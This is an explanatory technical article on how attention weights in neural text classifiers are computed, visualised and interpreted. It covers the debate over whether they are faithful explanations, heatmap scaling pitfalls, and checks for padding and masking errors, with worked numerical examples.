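# Reading attention weights in neural text classifiers: what they show and what they do not

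## What is an attention weight in a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing a label, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news story. Many neural classifiers contain an attention layer, which computes one number, called an attention weight, for each word of the input. The weights are never negative and add up to one over the text. The layer multiplies the vector at each word's position by that word's weight and adds up the results, and the classifier computes its label from the sum.

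Attention comes from machine translation. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) proposed it because the translation networks of the time had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. By 2016 researchers had built it into classifiers. They also began to colour the words of a text by their weights and to read the colours as an explanation of why the classifier chose its label.

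### From four words to a label

Suppose a classifier that separates positive reviews from negative ones receives the review "the plot was dull". The software first splits the text into tokens, here the four words, and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, that training adjusts. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (Oktarian, Luthfi and colleagues, 2026), a student course project on computer game reviews, used 20,000 entries with 128 numbers each.

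At this stage the vector for "dull" is the same in every review that contains the word. The encoder then produces a new vector for each token that also depends on the surrounding text. In classifiers from 2016 to 2020, the encoder is usually a recurrent network, which processes the text one token at a time and updates a running summary. The common designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), use learned gates to control how much of the old summary is kept at each step. A bidirectional encoder runs one such network from left to right and another from right to left, then joins their outputs at each position. The joined vector at position t is the hidden state h_t.

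So the hidden state at "the" depends on "dull", three words further on. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that each hidden state in their translation system holds information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words near its own position. This matters a good deal when reading attention weights, because they apply to hidden states.

The attention layer now turns each hidden state into a score and the scores into shares:

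u_t = tanh(W h_t + b)

α_t = exp(u_t · c) / Σ_j exp(u_j · c)

The matrix W and the vector b are learned. The function tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, which gives the transformed hidden state u_t. The context vector c is also learned and is the same for every text. Its dot product with u_t is a single number, the attention score of position t. The second line is the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials over all positions j. The result, α_t, is the attention weight.

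W, b and c start from random values, and training adjusts them, along with the rest of the network, to lower the classification error, without any labels marking which words are important.

Suppose the four scores come out as 0, 1, 0 and 3.

| Token | Score | Exponential of score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| plot | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| was | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| dull | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 |

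The exponentials sum to 24.80, so "dull" gets a weight of 20.09 / 24.80, or 0.81. Only the differences between scores affect the weights. Adding ten to all four scores would leave the weights unchanged, while a lead of two points, as "dull" has over "plot", always means about 7.4 times the weight. No finite score produces a weight of exactly zero. A word's weight also depends on the other tokens in the review. If "dull" had the same score of 3 in a review with 99 other tokens that all scored 0, its weight would be 0.17.

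The layer then forms the weighted sum 0.04 h_1 + 0.11 h_2 + 0.04 h_3 + 0.81 h_4. An output layer takes the dot product of this vector with learned parameters θ to get the class score, then converts the score into a probability. Because the weighted sum and the dot product are both sums of products, the class score equals the sum over positions of α_t (θ · h_t). Each position contributes its attention weight times θ · h_t, which measures how strongly its hidden state indicates the label. If θ · h_t is −2 at "dull", −1 at "plot" and 0 at the other two positions, the class score is about −1.73 and the probability of a positive review is about 15%.

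The weight is only one factor in that product, and it is never negative. A weight of 0.81 on "dull" looks the same on a heatmap whether the hidden state at that word pushes the prediction towards negative or positive. A heavily weighted hidden state also adds almost nothing if θ · h_t is near zero.

### Other encoders, other scores

How much a hidden state reflects words other than its own depends on the encoder. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, trained classifiers with recurrent encoders, with convolutional encoders, and with no encoder. Their convolutional encoder combines each word with at most two neighbours on either side, so "dull" at the end of a long review could not affect the hidden state at the beginning. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, included an "average" variant that applies a small transformation to each embedding separately.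 A weight on position t in that variant is a weight on word t, whereas in a bidirectional recurrent network it is a weight on a summary of word t and the text on both sides of it.

The scoring formula varies too. The version above is additive attention. In the translation system the score compares each source position with the current state of the decoder, the part that writes the output, so the weights change with every word of the translation. A classifier of a single text has one output, and a fixed c can take the place of that changing state. The other common choice, scaled dot-product attention, skips the tanh step and divides the dot product of hidden state and query vector by the square root of their length. Oktarian and colleagues write the formula with no context vector at all, which yields one weight per word only if W already reduces each hidden state to a single number. (Their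 reported total of 4,929,027 parameters fits this: a two-layer encoder and a two-class output layer of the stated sizes leave exactly 513 for the attention layer, 512 weights and one constant.)

### Words within sentences, sentences within a document

*Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network for longer texts, with two attention layers that mirror the structure of a document. A bidirectional GRU processes the words of one sentence and gives each word a hidden state of 100 numbers. A word-level attention layer combines these into a single sentence vector. A second GRU then runs over the sentence vectors, so that each sentence's hidden state also reflects the neighbouring sentences. A second attention layer, with its own W, b and c, weights these hidden states and adds them into a document vector, from which the output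 layer computes the label.

A review of five sentences therefore has six sets of weights, one for the words in each sentence and one for the sentences themselves. Each set sums to one, so word weights from different sentences cannot be compared directly. For example, Yang and colleagues illustrate their idea with a Yelp review that ends with the sentence "Highly recommend". Its two words share a total weight of one, so both would get sizeable weights even if the sentence as a whole received almost none.

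Yang and colleagues describe c as a fixed query, roughly "what is the informative word". Setting c to zero gives every position the same score and therefore the same weight, so the otherwise identical network takes a plain average and can be compared with the full one. On their 2013 set of Yelp reviews, the full network reached 68.2% accuracy and the averaging version 67.0%. Across all six datasets, the learned weights raised accuracy by between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points. The best earlier system had scored 65.1% on the same Yelp reviews, so the averaging network accounted for more than half of the improvement on that dataset.

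### Self-attention in transformers

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. The transformer has no recurrent encoder and uses attention to move information between words. For each token, the network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A softmax over j turns the scores into weights, and the new vector for token i is the weighted sum of the values. According to *Introduction to Transformers* (2023), the advantage is that any position can draw on any other in one step, whereas a recurrent or convolutional network may need two or more.

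Each token thus has its own distribution over the text. The network also computes attention several times in parallel, in heads with separate learned parameters, and stacks these heads in layers. The original encoder had six layers of eight heads, which produce 768 weights for "the plot was dull" instead of four, and about one and a half million for a film review of 179 tokens. From the second layer up, the weights apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. A residual connection also adds each layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the attention step. Anyone who draws a heatmap of a transformer has to choose among these distributions or average them. Some of them put much of their weight on special tokens or on an "attention sink", a token, often the first, that carries little information about the text.

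### How the weights came to pass for reasons

In translation, a bilingual reader can check the attention weights against the two sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other, and took bright cells to show which source positions the model "considered more important" for each French word. The bright cells for "European Economic Area" followed the reversed order of "zone économique européenne". For the "l'" of "l'homme", the weight fell on both "the" and "man", as it should, since the French article depends on the noun after it.

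A sentiment label corresponds to no particular word, so there is nothing comparable to check. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) recognised this limit in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They called attention an important way to explain neural models, "at least for tasks with an alignment modeled between inputs and outputs", and gave translation and summarisation as examples. Jain and Wallace quoted this sentence three years later as a summary of the common view, but left out the qualification. The omission may be fair, since most statements of the common view had dropped the qualification too.

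Yang and colleagues had by then claimed more broadly that attention in classifiers gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. This reading is appealing because the weights require no extra computation, attach to words, and sum to one like shares of responsibility. They also tend to look right. The student project on game reviews found high weights on "stunning", "smooth" and "love" in a positive review and on "terrible", "crashes" and "boring" in a negative one, and concluded that attention had improved interpretability. Such examples are weak evidence for any claim about attention, but people still argue from them in 2026. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) is more careful. It presents attention over the sentences of a court case as a useful explanation of which statutes a model predicts, then checks how the predictions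 change when the highest-weighted sentences are removed.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two senses in which an explanation can be good. It is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds sensible but has no connection with how the model works. The judge would be better off with an odd-looking explanation.

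Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical system that produces heatmaps, highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the better-looking maps and make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the output. An explanation can therefore be useful to people without being faithful. People's approval doesn't prove faithfulness either, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to attention, arguing that the claim that a mechanism is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified.

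Two studies support the separation. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) reports that crowd workers found a sentiment model's trained attention weights sensible 93.3% of the time. But it took about 17 attempts to find the word with the most influence on the output by following those weights, which was worse than the random baseline. *ICE* (2026) tested three language models on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which people have marked the words that justify each answer. Across 351 to 493 examples per model, the overlap between the attention scores and the human marks had practically no correlation with how faithful the scores were (0.033 at most). Gradient scores did no better. Samples of that size are usually large enough to detect a correlation of 0.15, so any link in these models is very weak.

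Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation shorter than the computation it describes must leave something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful one. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. For example, a method might fail on question answering but work well enough on film reviews.

### Erasure and gradients

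Testing faithfulness requires another measure of what drove the output. One of the two main measures researchers have used is erasure, which removes part of the input and records how the output changes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word was removed, averaged over the test examples that contain it. Words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" scored highest. Some words had negative scores, which means that the model did better without them, something an attention weight cannot show. For example, deleting "revelatory" helped the model classify the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams".

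Erasure can target either the word or its attention weight, and the results may differ. Deleting the word and running the encoder again removes its influence everywhere. Serrano and Smith instead kept the encoder's hidden states unchanged, set the chosen attention weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. Without rescaling, the summed vector would shrink in a way that never occurred in training. In the running example, zeroing "dull" leaves weights of about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21 on "the", "plot" and "was". The hidden states at those positions may still contain information about "dull", because the encoder read it before the erasure, so this method tests the importance of a hidden state rather than the importance of a word.

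Gradient-based importance measures how sensitive the output is to a quantity, without changing that quantity. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each number in a word's embedding and uses its size as that number's importance. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) describes the method as finding the words that need to change least to change the class score most. We can also take the derivative with respect to an attention weight. For the simple output layer above, if the weights are treated as free quantities, that derivative is θ · h_t, the factor that an attention heatmap leaves out.

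Gradients and erasure are both imperfect measures of a word's importance to a model. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, and because networks are far from linear, larger changes may have a different effect. Li, Chen and colleagues saw this problem with the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Their simple recurrent network correctly classified it as very negative, although nearly all the gradient importance lay on the second clause. Erasing a word may leave a text unlike anything the model saw in training.

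### What the reader of a heatmap infers

Serrano and Smith state the usual inference in its most modest form, as a ranking: if one position has more attention than another, its hidden state mattered more to the output. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) describes a stronger assumption that people make in practice, that the weight α_t faithfully measures how important the input *word* x_t was for the decision. But α_t is the weight on the hidden state h_t, into which the encoder has also mixed information from other words.

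On a weaker reading, held by Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) in *Attention is not not Explanation*, attention provides *an* explanation, possibly one of several, and gives a partial view of the model's internals as an easily understood weighting of hidden states. Few people who look at a review with its words coloured by attention weight stop there. Jain and Wallace show a rambling complaint about a film, with the word "waste" highlighted and a model output of 0.01, which means the model is close to certain that the review is negative. It is easy to conclude that "waste" is largely responsible for that output. This conclusion implies that removing "waste" would change the output, that removing a word with a low weight would change it less, and that attention weights highlighting quite different words would not have produced the same output.

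## How are attention weights turned into pictures and statistics?

The heatmap of the film complaint, with "waste" highlighted, depended on decisions that had nothing to do with the classifier. Somebody chose that complaint out of thousands of reviews, and somebody chose the colour scale, which can make the same weights look emphatic or flat.

### Shaded text

Most heatmaps of text colour the background of each word according to its weight. They show only which positions within a single text received more weight than the others. The direction of the colour scale varies. *Improving Review Representations with User Attention and Product Attention for Sentiment Classification* (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2018) uses darker colours for higher weights, whereas *Opening the Black Box* (Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues, 2023) uses lighter ones.

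A hierarchical attention network assigns weights to both sentences and words. Yang and colleagues print one sentence per line, with the sentence's weight (p_s) in red and each word's weight (p_w) in blue. Multiplying p_w by p_s would make words from different sentences comparable, but they display √p_s × p_w so that the main words of unimportant sentences stay visible.

Suppose two sentences have weights of 0.64 and 0.04, and each contains a word with a weight of 0.5. The plain products are 0.32 and 0.02, a ratio of sixteen to one. The displayed values are 0.4 and 0.1, a ratio of four to one. This is reasonable for showing the main words of every sentence, but it understates how much more weight the heavier sentence has.

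### Token-by-token matrices

In a transformer, every token has its own distribution of attention weights over the text, so the weights are usually shown as a grid. Each row holds the weights used to compute one token's new vector and sums to one. Each column corresponds to a token being attended to, so a vertical stripe means that many tokens put weight on the same token.

Letarte, Paradis and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of Self-Attention for Sentiment Analysis*, drew such grids for a small transformer classifier with a single attention head. On news topics, they found vertical stripes at words such as "microsoft" and "settlement". On reviews, most of the weight lay close to the diagonal, so words drew on their near neighbours, as with "never" and "disappointed". A grid suits questions about which words the layer combines, but getting a single score per word requires adding up the columns.

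Letarte and colleagues backed the pictures with statistics from the test sets. On average, 63% of the weight lay within three positions of the diagonal for three sentiment datasets, compared with 16% for three topic datasets. Equal weights over a 100-word text would put about 7% there. They reported leaving a fourth sentiment dataset out of the average because the classifier did badly on it and only 11% of the weight fell near the diagonal. Including it lowers the sentiment average to 50%. The reviews in this fourth dataset are a subset of those in another dataset where the diagonal pattern did appear, so being a review isn't enough to produce the pattern.

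### Averages by position and word class

Averaging attention weights over many texts shows what a model does in general. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a large pretrained transformer with 144 attention heads. On average, four heads put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token.

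For a classifier with one weight per word, the equivalent plot shows average weight against position in the text. Texts differ in length, so plotting by word number would mix the ends of short reviews with the middles of long ones. *AttentionViz* (2023), a visualisation tool, divides each token's position by the sentence length before colouring the token, and the same step works for averages. If we cut every review into tenths, equal weights would put about 0.10 of the total weight in each tenth, whatever the review's length.

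Averages by word need similar care because a word's weight depends partly on the length of the text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Sentence-Level Sentiment Analysis for Amazon Product Reviews*, considered taking the maximum, sum or mean of a word's weights over all sentences. A sum favours frequent words, and a maximum can depend on one unusual sentence. They used the mean and found that product words such as "fender" ranked above words such as "great". Their ranking doesn't correct for review length. If every word in a review gets equal weight, each gets 0.2 in a five-word review and 0.02 in a fifty-word one, so words that tend to occur in short reviews will rank high even if the classifier gives them no more weight than the words around them.

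A mean also doesn't show how much the weights vary. Yang and colleagues plotted the distribution of weights for the word "good" in their Yelp test reviews, separately for each star rating. The weights ranged from near zero to near one, clustering at the low end in one-star reviews and moving up as the rating rose.

### Colour scales

A common way to scale the colours is to divide every weight by the largest one in the text. The top word then gets full colour whatever its weight, so a top weight of 0.02 in a 200-token review looks as dark as one of 0.8 in a five-token review. *MINT* (2025), a paper on models that process images, subtracts the smallest weight and then divides by the range. This formula would turn nearly equal weights of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 in a three-word text into 0, 0.33 and 1.

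*Attention-based Clinical Note Summarization* (2021) applied a quantile transformation to its sentence weights because they varied too little for a vivid heatmap. The transformation keeps the weights in order but spreads them out to fit a bell curve. The researchers hoped the colours would save clinicians reading time, but a clinician who skips the pale sentences is relying on differences that the transformation enlarged.

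Processing can also make the weights in a map look more even than they are. Li and colleagues describe applying a softmax to the attention weights before plotting them for a single review, although a softmax had already produced those weights. In the running example "the plot was dull", a second softmax would cut the weight of "dull" from 0.81 to 0.41 and raise that of "the" from 0.04 to 0.19.

Two numbers help readers interpret the colours. One is the ratio of a weight to 1/T, the weight each of the T tokens would get if all weights were equal. The other is the effective number of attended tokens, exp(H), where H = −Σ α_t ln α_t is the entropy of the weights. exp(H) is 1 when one token has all the weight and T when all tokens have the same weight.

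If the other four weights in the five-token text are 0.05 each, the token at 0.8 contributes 0.8 × 0.223 = 0.179 to the entropy, and the other four contribute 4 × 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.599. The total is 0.778, and exp(0.778) is about 2.2. The table compares this text with the long review, assuming that the review's other 199 tokens share the remaining weight equally.

| | Five-token text | 200-token review |
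|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Colour of that token after dividing by the largest weight | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform share | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Ratio of largest weight to uniform share | 4 | 4 |
| Effective number of tokens | 2.2 | 197 |

The ratio is 4 in both texts because each top token got four times an equal share, so it can't distinguish them. But the top token supplies 80% of the total weight in the short text and 2% in the long one, where the layer is close to taking a plain average. The effective number captures that difference but doesn't show which tokens had the weight. It makes sense to report both the ratio and the effective number.

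Ratios are also hard to compare across texts of different lengths, because the highest possible ratio is T, the number of tokens in the text. A ratio in a five-token text can never exceed 5, while a weight of 0.8 in a 200-token review gives a ratio of 160. A few long texts can therefore dominate an average of ratios.

Both numbers have precedents. *BatchEval* (2024) studied language models in which the token at position x can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. It multiplied each of that token's weights by x before plotting, which gives the ratio to the uniform share. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 went to the separator markers, and compared this with the uniform share. The markers usually occur twice in a passage of 128 tokens, so equal weights would have given them 1/64, or 1.6%. They also reported an entropy of 3.89 for the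 last layer's attention from the marker at the start of the text, which corresponds to equal attention to about 49 tokens.

In *Paying Attention to Attention*, Freeman, Merriman and colleagues (2018) used the effective number, which they called perplexity, to find heatmaps whose weights were too even to highlight any message. They had built a hierarchical attention network to decide when an airline's chatbot should hand a customer over to a person, and they shaded the customer's messages by weight to help that person find the problem quickly. They called a conversation of N messages uniform if its effective number was within 0.5 of N, and 20% of 1,268 escalated conversations qualified. They found this threshold too loose, because weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 have an effective number of 2.59 and would count as uniform, which they "greatly disagreed with". They settled on 0.18, so fewer than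 20% of the conversations were uniform under the stricter threshold.

For conversations with flat attention maps, they drew a different picture, based on how much the weights had shifted as each message arrived. This may well help a busy agent, but it shows changes in the weights rather than the weights themselves. The flat map was already informative, since it showed that the network had weighted all the messages about equally.

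A fixed scale with a legend avoids many of these problems. *iScore* (2024), a tool for inspecting models that score written summaries, uses a single linear colour ramp, shows the exact weight when the user points at a word, and marks exact zeros in bright red. On a long text, a fixed scale from zero to one would leave nearly everything pale. Dividing each weight by the value it would have if attention were uniform, and colouring the result on the same scale for every text, keeps differences visible and shows how large they are.

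### How readers judge the colours

Even when a heatmap is carefully scaled, more than colour can affect how people read it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences each, with words coloured at random, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important a given word was to the model. Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and they fell in longer sentences. They also depended on how a word's colour ranked within its sentence, which suggests that readers compare colours with one another instead of using a fixed standard.

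Words with strong sentiment got higher ratings too, although the colours were random. Readers seem to have confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant saw a full stop coloured red and rated it only 3, unsure why it would be important. The sentiment effect did not recur in a follow-up with scores from a real model, so it is less certain than the word-length effect, which appeared in all three studies. Replacing the coloured backgrounds with bar charts removed the influence of word length.

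### Merging word pieces

Many transformer tokenizers split rarer words into pieces, and each piece gets its own attention weight. Suppose a text contains "unwatchable" as three pieces with weights of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15, and "dull" as one token with a weight of 0.30. Adding the three weights gives "unwatchable" 0.40 and ranks it first, but averaging them gives it 0.13, which leaves "dull" first.

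Summing the weights of a word's pieces gives the word's share of the total weight and keeps the total at one. But a three-piece word would get 0.30 if all weights were equal, so "unwatchable" has only 1.3 times its uniform share, while "dull" has 3 times its share. In a matrix, the rows need merging as well. Clark and colleagues, who had to merge about 8% of the words in their data, summed the attention going to a split word and averaged the attention coming from it, so each row still adds up to one.

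### Tools in 2025 and 2026

Current tools mostly display self-attention in transformers. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, which has three views. The head view draws lines between tokens, the model view shows all layers and heads on one screen, and the neuron view shows how individual neurons produce the weights. BertViz runs in a notebook with most models from the Hugging Face library. exBERT has an attention view, which sums attention over the heads the user selects, and a corpus view, which summarises what a chosen token's hidden representation has in common with similar ones. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) covers both tools and warns against treating the weights they display as faithful explanations.

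AttentionViz plots queries and keys from many inputs as points in a shared space to show patterns across a whole head. *AnimatedLLM* (2026) lists two more recent tools, both for people with some technical knowledge. Transformer Explainer shows how the language model GPT-2 predicts the next token, and LLM Visualization goes through the matrix multiplications one at a time. They are good for learning how a transformer works, but neither is designed to explain a classifier's label.

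### Choosing which texts to show

When attention weights are displayed one text at a time, someone has to choose which texts to show. Wu and colleagues built a classifier with one attention layer tied to the reviewer and another tied to the product. To validate the idea, they showed three Yelp reviews. In one, the reviewer layer gave more weight to "love" and the product layer to "cool". Their dataset has 78,966 reviews, a tenth of which were set aside for testing.

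Three good examples are easy to find among 7,900 test reviews. If an attention layer put its largest weight on a random word in each review, and one word in ten expressed sentiment, about 790 heatmaps would still highlight a sentiment word. The examples that Wu and colleagues chose may be typical, but readers can't tell from the pictures alone.

Letarte and colleagues drew their additional matrices at random and computed statistics over whole test sets, which is much stronger evidence than a few examples. When only a few examples are practical, a picture can still suggest something to test. Ballout and colleagues studied a BERT model trained on nested arithmetic problems and noticed that layer 10 often put most weight on the partial answers, more clearly than the final layer, 12. They did not report how often this happened, but they then retrained the model with almost everything frozen except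 one layer. On their simplified problems, retraining layer 10 gave 86.1% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for layer 12.

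## What does near-zero attention on padding tell us?

Most of an attention map is hard to check because nobody knows in advance how much weight a word like "dull" should get in a film review. Padding is easier to check because these filler symbols carry no information about the review, so any weight on them looks like a mistake. A common first check on a new attention layer is to confirm that padding gets almost no weight. How informative a pass is depends on whether the layer has a mask.

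### Padding and masks

Networks process texts in batches, and all texts in a batch must have the same length, so software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. In *Effects of padding on LSTMs and CNNs*, Dwarampudi and Reddy (2019) padded 157,860 tweets to 93 tokens, the length of the longest. They preferred this to cutting the longer tweets, which loses words. The padding token has its own embedding, and by default the network processes it like any other word.

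A mask is such an instruction. For a review of 20 tokens padded to 200, it sets the scores of the 180 padding positions to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions get a weight of exactly zero and the weights of the 20 tokens sum to one. In practice, programmers add a large negative number to the padding scores. *MaBERT* (Kim and Park, 2026) does this in the attention layer on top of its text encoder. The exponential of a number like −10,000 is too small for a computer to store, so the weight comes out as zero.

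With a mask in place, even a network with random parameters puts near-zero attention on padding, so checking for it tests only the masking code.

Without a mask, the weight on padding depends on learned parameters. Before training, all scores are roughly equal, so 180 padding tokens in a 200-token input get about 90% of the weight. If the trained network gives them much less, it has learned to distinguish padding from text. This is very easy to learn because padding is always the same symbol with the same embedding, whereas picking out "dull" requires separating it from thousands of other words.

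Readers often can't tell from a published formula alone whether a low weight on padding was learned or built in. Oktarian and colleagues, for example, write their softmax as a sum over all L positions, with no term for a mask.

### Adding up the small weights

Suppose the layer has no mask, the 20 real tokens all have the same score, and the 180 padding tokens score 3 points lower. If we scale the exponentials so that each real token contributes 1, each padding token contributes e^−3, or 0.0498. The total is 20 + 180 × 0.0498 = 28.96, so each padding token gets a weight of 0.0498 / 28.96 = 0.0017. On a heatmap that is indistinguishable from zero, but the 180 padding tokens together hold 31% of the weight.

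With n real tokens, m padding tokens and a score gap of g, the padding's total share is

m e^(−g) / (n + m e^(−g))

| Padding tokens | Score gap | Weight of each padding token | Total weight on padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 | 0.0050 | 90% |
| 180 | 3 | 0.0017 | 31% |
| 180 | 5 | 0.0003 | 6% |
| 20 | 3 | 0.0024 | 5% |

The weight on each padding token can even fall as the total weight on padding rises. At a gap of 3, each padding token gets more weight when there are 20 of them than when there are 180, although the total is far smaller. Anyone reporting this check should therefore give the sum. The gap has to be at least 6.8 to keep the sum below 1% in the 200-token case.

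A 31% share of attention on padding matters to the output. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), a theoretical paper on transformers, splits the result of an attention step into a sum over the informative positions and a sum over the padding, both divided by the same total. In the example, the text vector is therefore 0.69 times what the words alone would give, plus 0.31 times the average hidden state at the padding. Suppose the words alone would give a review a class score of −1.73, or a 15% probability of being positive. If the hidden states at the padding add nothing to the class score, it moves to −1.19 and the probability rises to 23%. In a batch where the same review needs only 20 padding tokens, the probability would be 16%, so the prediction depends partly on which other reviews are in the batch.

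### A classifier that uses its padding

Weight on padding isn't always a fault. *PARE* (Rathore, Badola and colleagues, 2021) presents a classifier that decides which relations hold between two named entities, such as a person and a nationality, from sentences that mention both. BERT encodes the sentences, and an attention layer with a separate query vector for each relation combines the hidden states. Rathore and colleagues deliberately left padding unmasked in the attention layer.

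In 1,000 correctly classified cases, a relation's query put 0.07% of its attention weight on padding when the relation held and 88.35% when it didn't. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a query that matches no relevant words can put its weight on padding, which the output layer has learned to treat as a sign that the relation is absent. Blocking attention to padding during training lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by 3.1 points on one news dataset, where the full model scored 53.4 out of 100. The drop on three other datasets was 2.3, 1.9 and 0.1 points, so the padding was useful in most of these settings but not essential.

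The usual BERT mask stops words from attending to padding but lets padding attend to words, so the hidden states at padding positions can vary with the text. Rathore and colleagues may therefore not be quite right when they suggest that padding works well here because its hidden states are the same for every passage.

Heavy weight on tokens without content is also common inside transformers, and *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) found it on the blank borders of padded images. A heatmap that colours only the words may therefore show a small part of the total weight. When a relation doesn't hold, a heatmap of Rathore and colleagues' classifier without the padding would leave out nearly nine tenths of the weight.

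### Faults that the check catches and misses

*Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) describes padding mistakes as a recurring problem in working systems. In the widely used Hugging Face library, for instance, leaving out the attention mask can make a model treat padding as real input. Summing the attention weights on padding detects that mistake in an attention layer but misses others.

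A check for near-zero attention on padding can miss a mask applied in the wrong place. Suppose the program computes the softmax over all 200 positions and only then sets the padding weights to zero. The check finds exact zeros, but if the softmax gave 31% of the weight to padding, the weights on the words sum to 0.69 unless the program rescales them, as Serrano and Smith did in their erasure tests. A heatmap that divides each weight by the largest one hides this fault, but adding up the weights on the real words reveals it.

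The mask can also be built for the wrong side. If the padding comes before the text but the mask assumes it comes after, the layer keeps positions 1 to 20, which are all padding, and discards every word of the review. With only five padding tokens, it keeps those five and the first fifteen words, and loses the last five. If the check takes the padding positions from the mask, it reports zero and won't detect this error. It has to look for the padding token itself, and that fails when the end-of-text marker doubles as padding. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) keeps the two tokens separate for a different reason, which is that training ignores errors on padding, so a model that used one token for both purposes would never learn when to stop writing.

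The side on which padding is added also affects the encoder. Dwarampudi and Reddy trained a four-layer LSTM to classify the sentiment of their tweets. Its test accuracy was 80.3% with padding in front and 50.1%, or chance, with padding behind. They compare this to a listener who loses track of what was said during a long silence, but accuracy on the training tweets was also 50.0%, so the network had failed to learn anything. A convolutional network, which keeps no running summary, scored about 75% either way. These are single figures for a network without an attention layer. A network with one can draw on the earlier positions directly and would probably suffer less.

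The hardest fault to see is a recurrent encoder that runs over the padding. If the padding follows the text, the left-to-right network reaches the first padding position just after the last word, so its hidden state there summarises the whole review. In an unmasked attention layer, weight on that position is effectively weight on the text, and a classifier with 31% of its weight on padding may still be using the words well. The right-to-left network reads 180 padding tokens first, so they have already changed its hidden state by the time it reaches the last word. A mask in the attention layer sets the padding weights to zero but does not remove this change from the hidden states of the words.

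Kim and Park measured such an effect in a model that alternates transformer layers with Mamba layers, which update a running state much as a recurrent network does. They held the text fixed, added more and more padding, and compared the encoder's representations with those from an unpadded run. The representations drifted further as the padding grew, and the drift nearly disappeared once they also zeroed the padding positions inside the encoder. Zeroing them after each block helped more than zeroing them before the state update. Kim and Park also trained a version with a mask in the final attention layer but no protection in the encoder. The mask sets the padding weights to zero, so this version passes the check. On film-review sentences it scored 92.2%, compared with 93.3% for the full model. That gap is smaller than the spread between training runs, so the drift is better evidence of the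 fault than the accuracy.

### Adding padding and comparing predictions

A more direct test, which doesn't use the attention weights, is to run one review without padding and with 10, 50 and 180 padding tokens, then compare the class scores. If the padding has no influence anywhere in the network, the class scores will agree up to rounding error. The table uses the 20-word review with 180 padding tokens and assumes that attention scores are equal among the words and equal among the padding tokens.

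| Network | Largest weight on one padding token | Total on padding | Total on real words | Prediction as padding grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, score gap of 3 | 0.0017 | 0.31 | 0.69 | changes |
| Mask after the softmax, no rescaling | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | changes |
| Mask for the wrong side | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | changes |
| Correct mask, encoder run over padding | 0 | 0 | 1 | changes |
| Correct masking throughout | 0 | 0 | 1 | stays the same |

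Himelstein and colleagues used this design to test how a missing mask affects language models. They put up to 128 padding tokens in front of a prompt and left them unmasked, so that ten models processed them as real input. Four or more padding tokens made the answers of three older or smaller models much worse. When asked whether it was human, Llama-2-7B answered normally with up to four padding tokens, returned nothing with eight and produced gibberish with sixteen. The Gemma models were hardly affected. All these models were trained with padding masked out, so a classifier trained without a mask might tolerate padding better.

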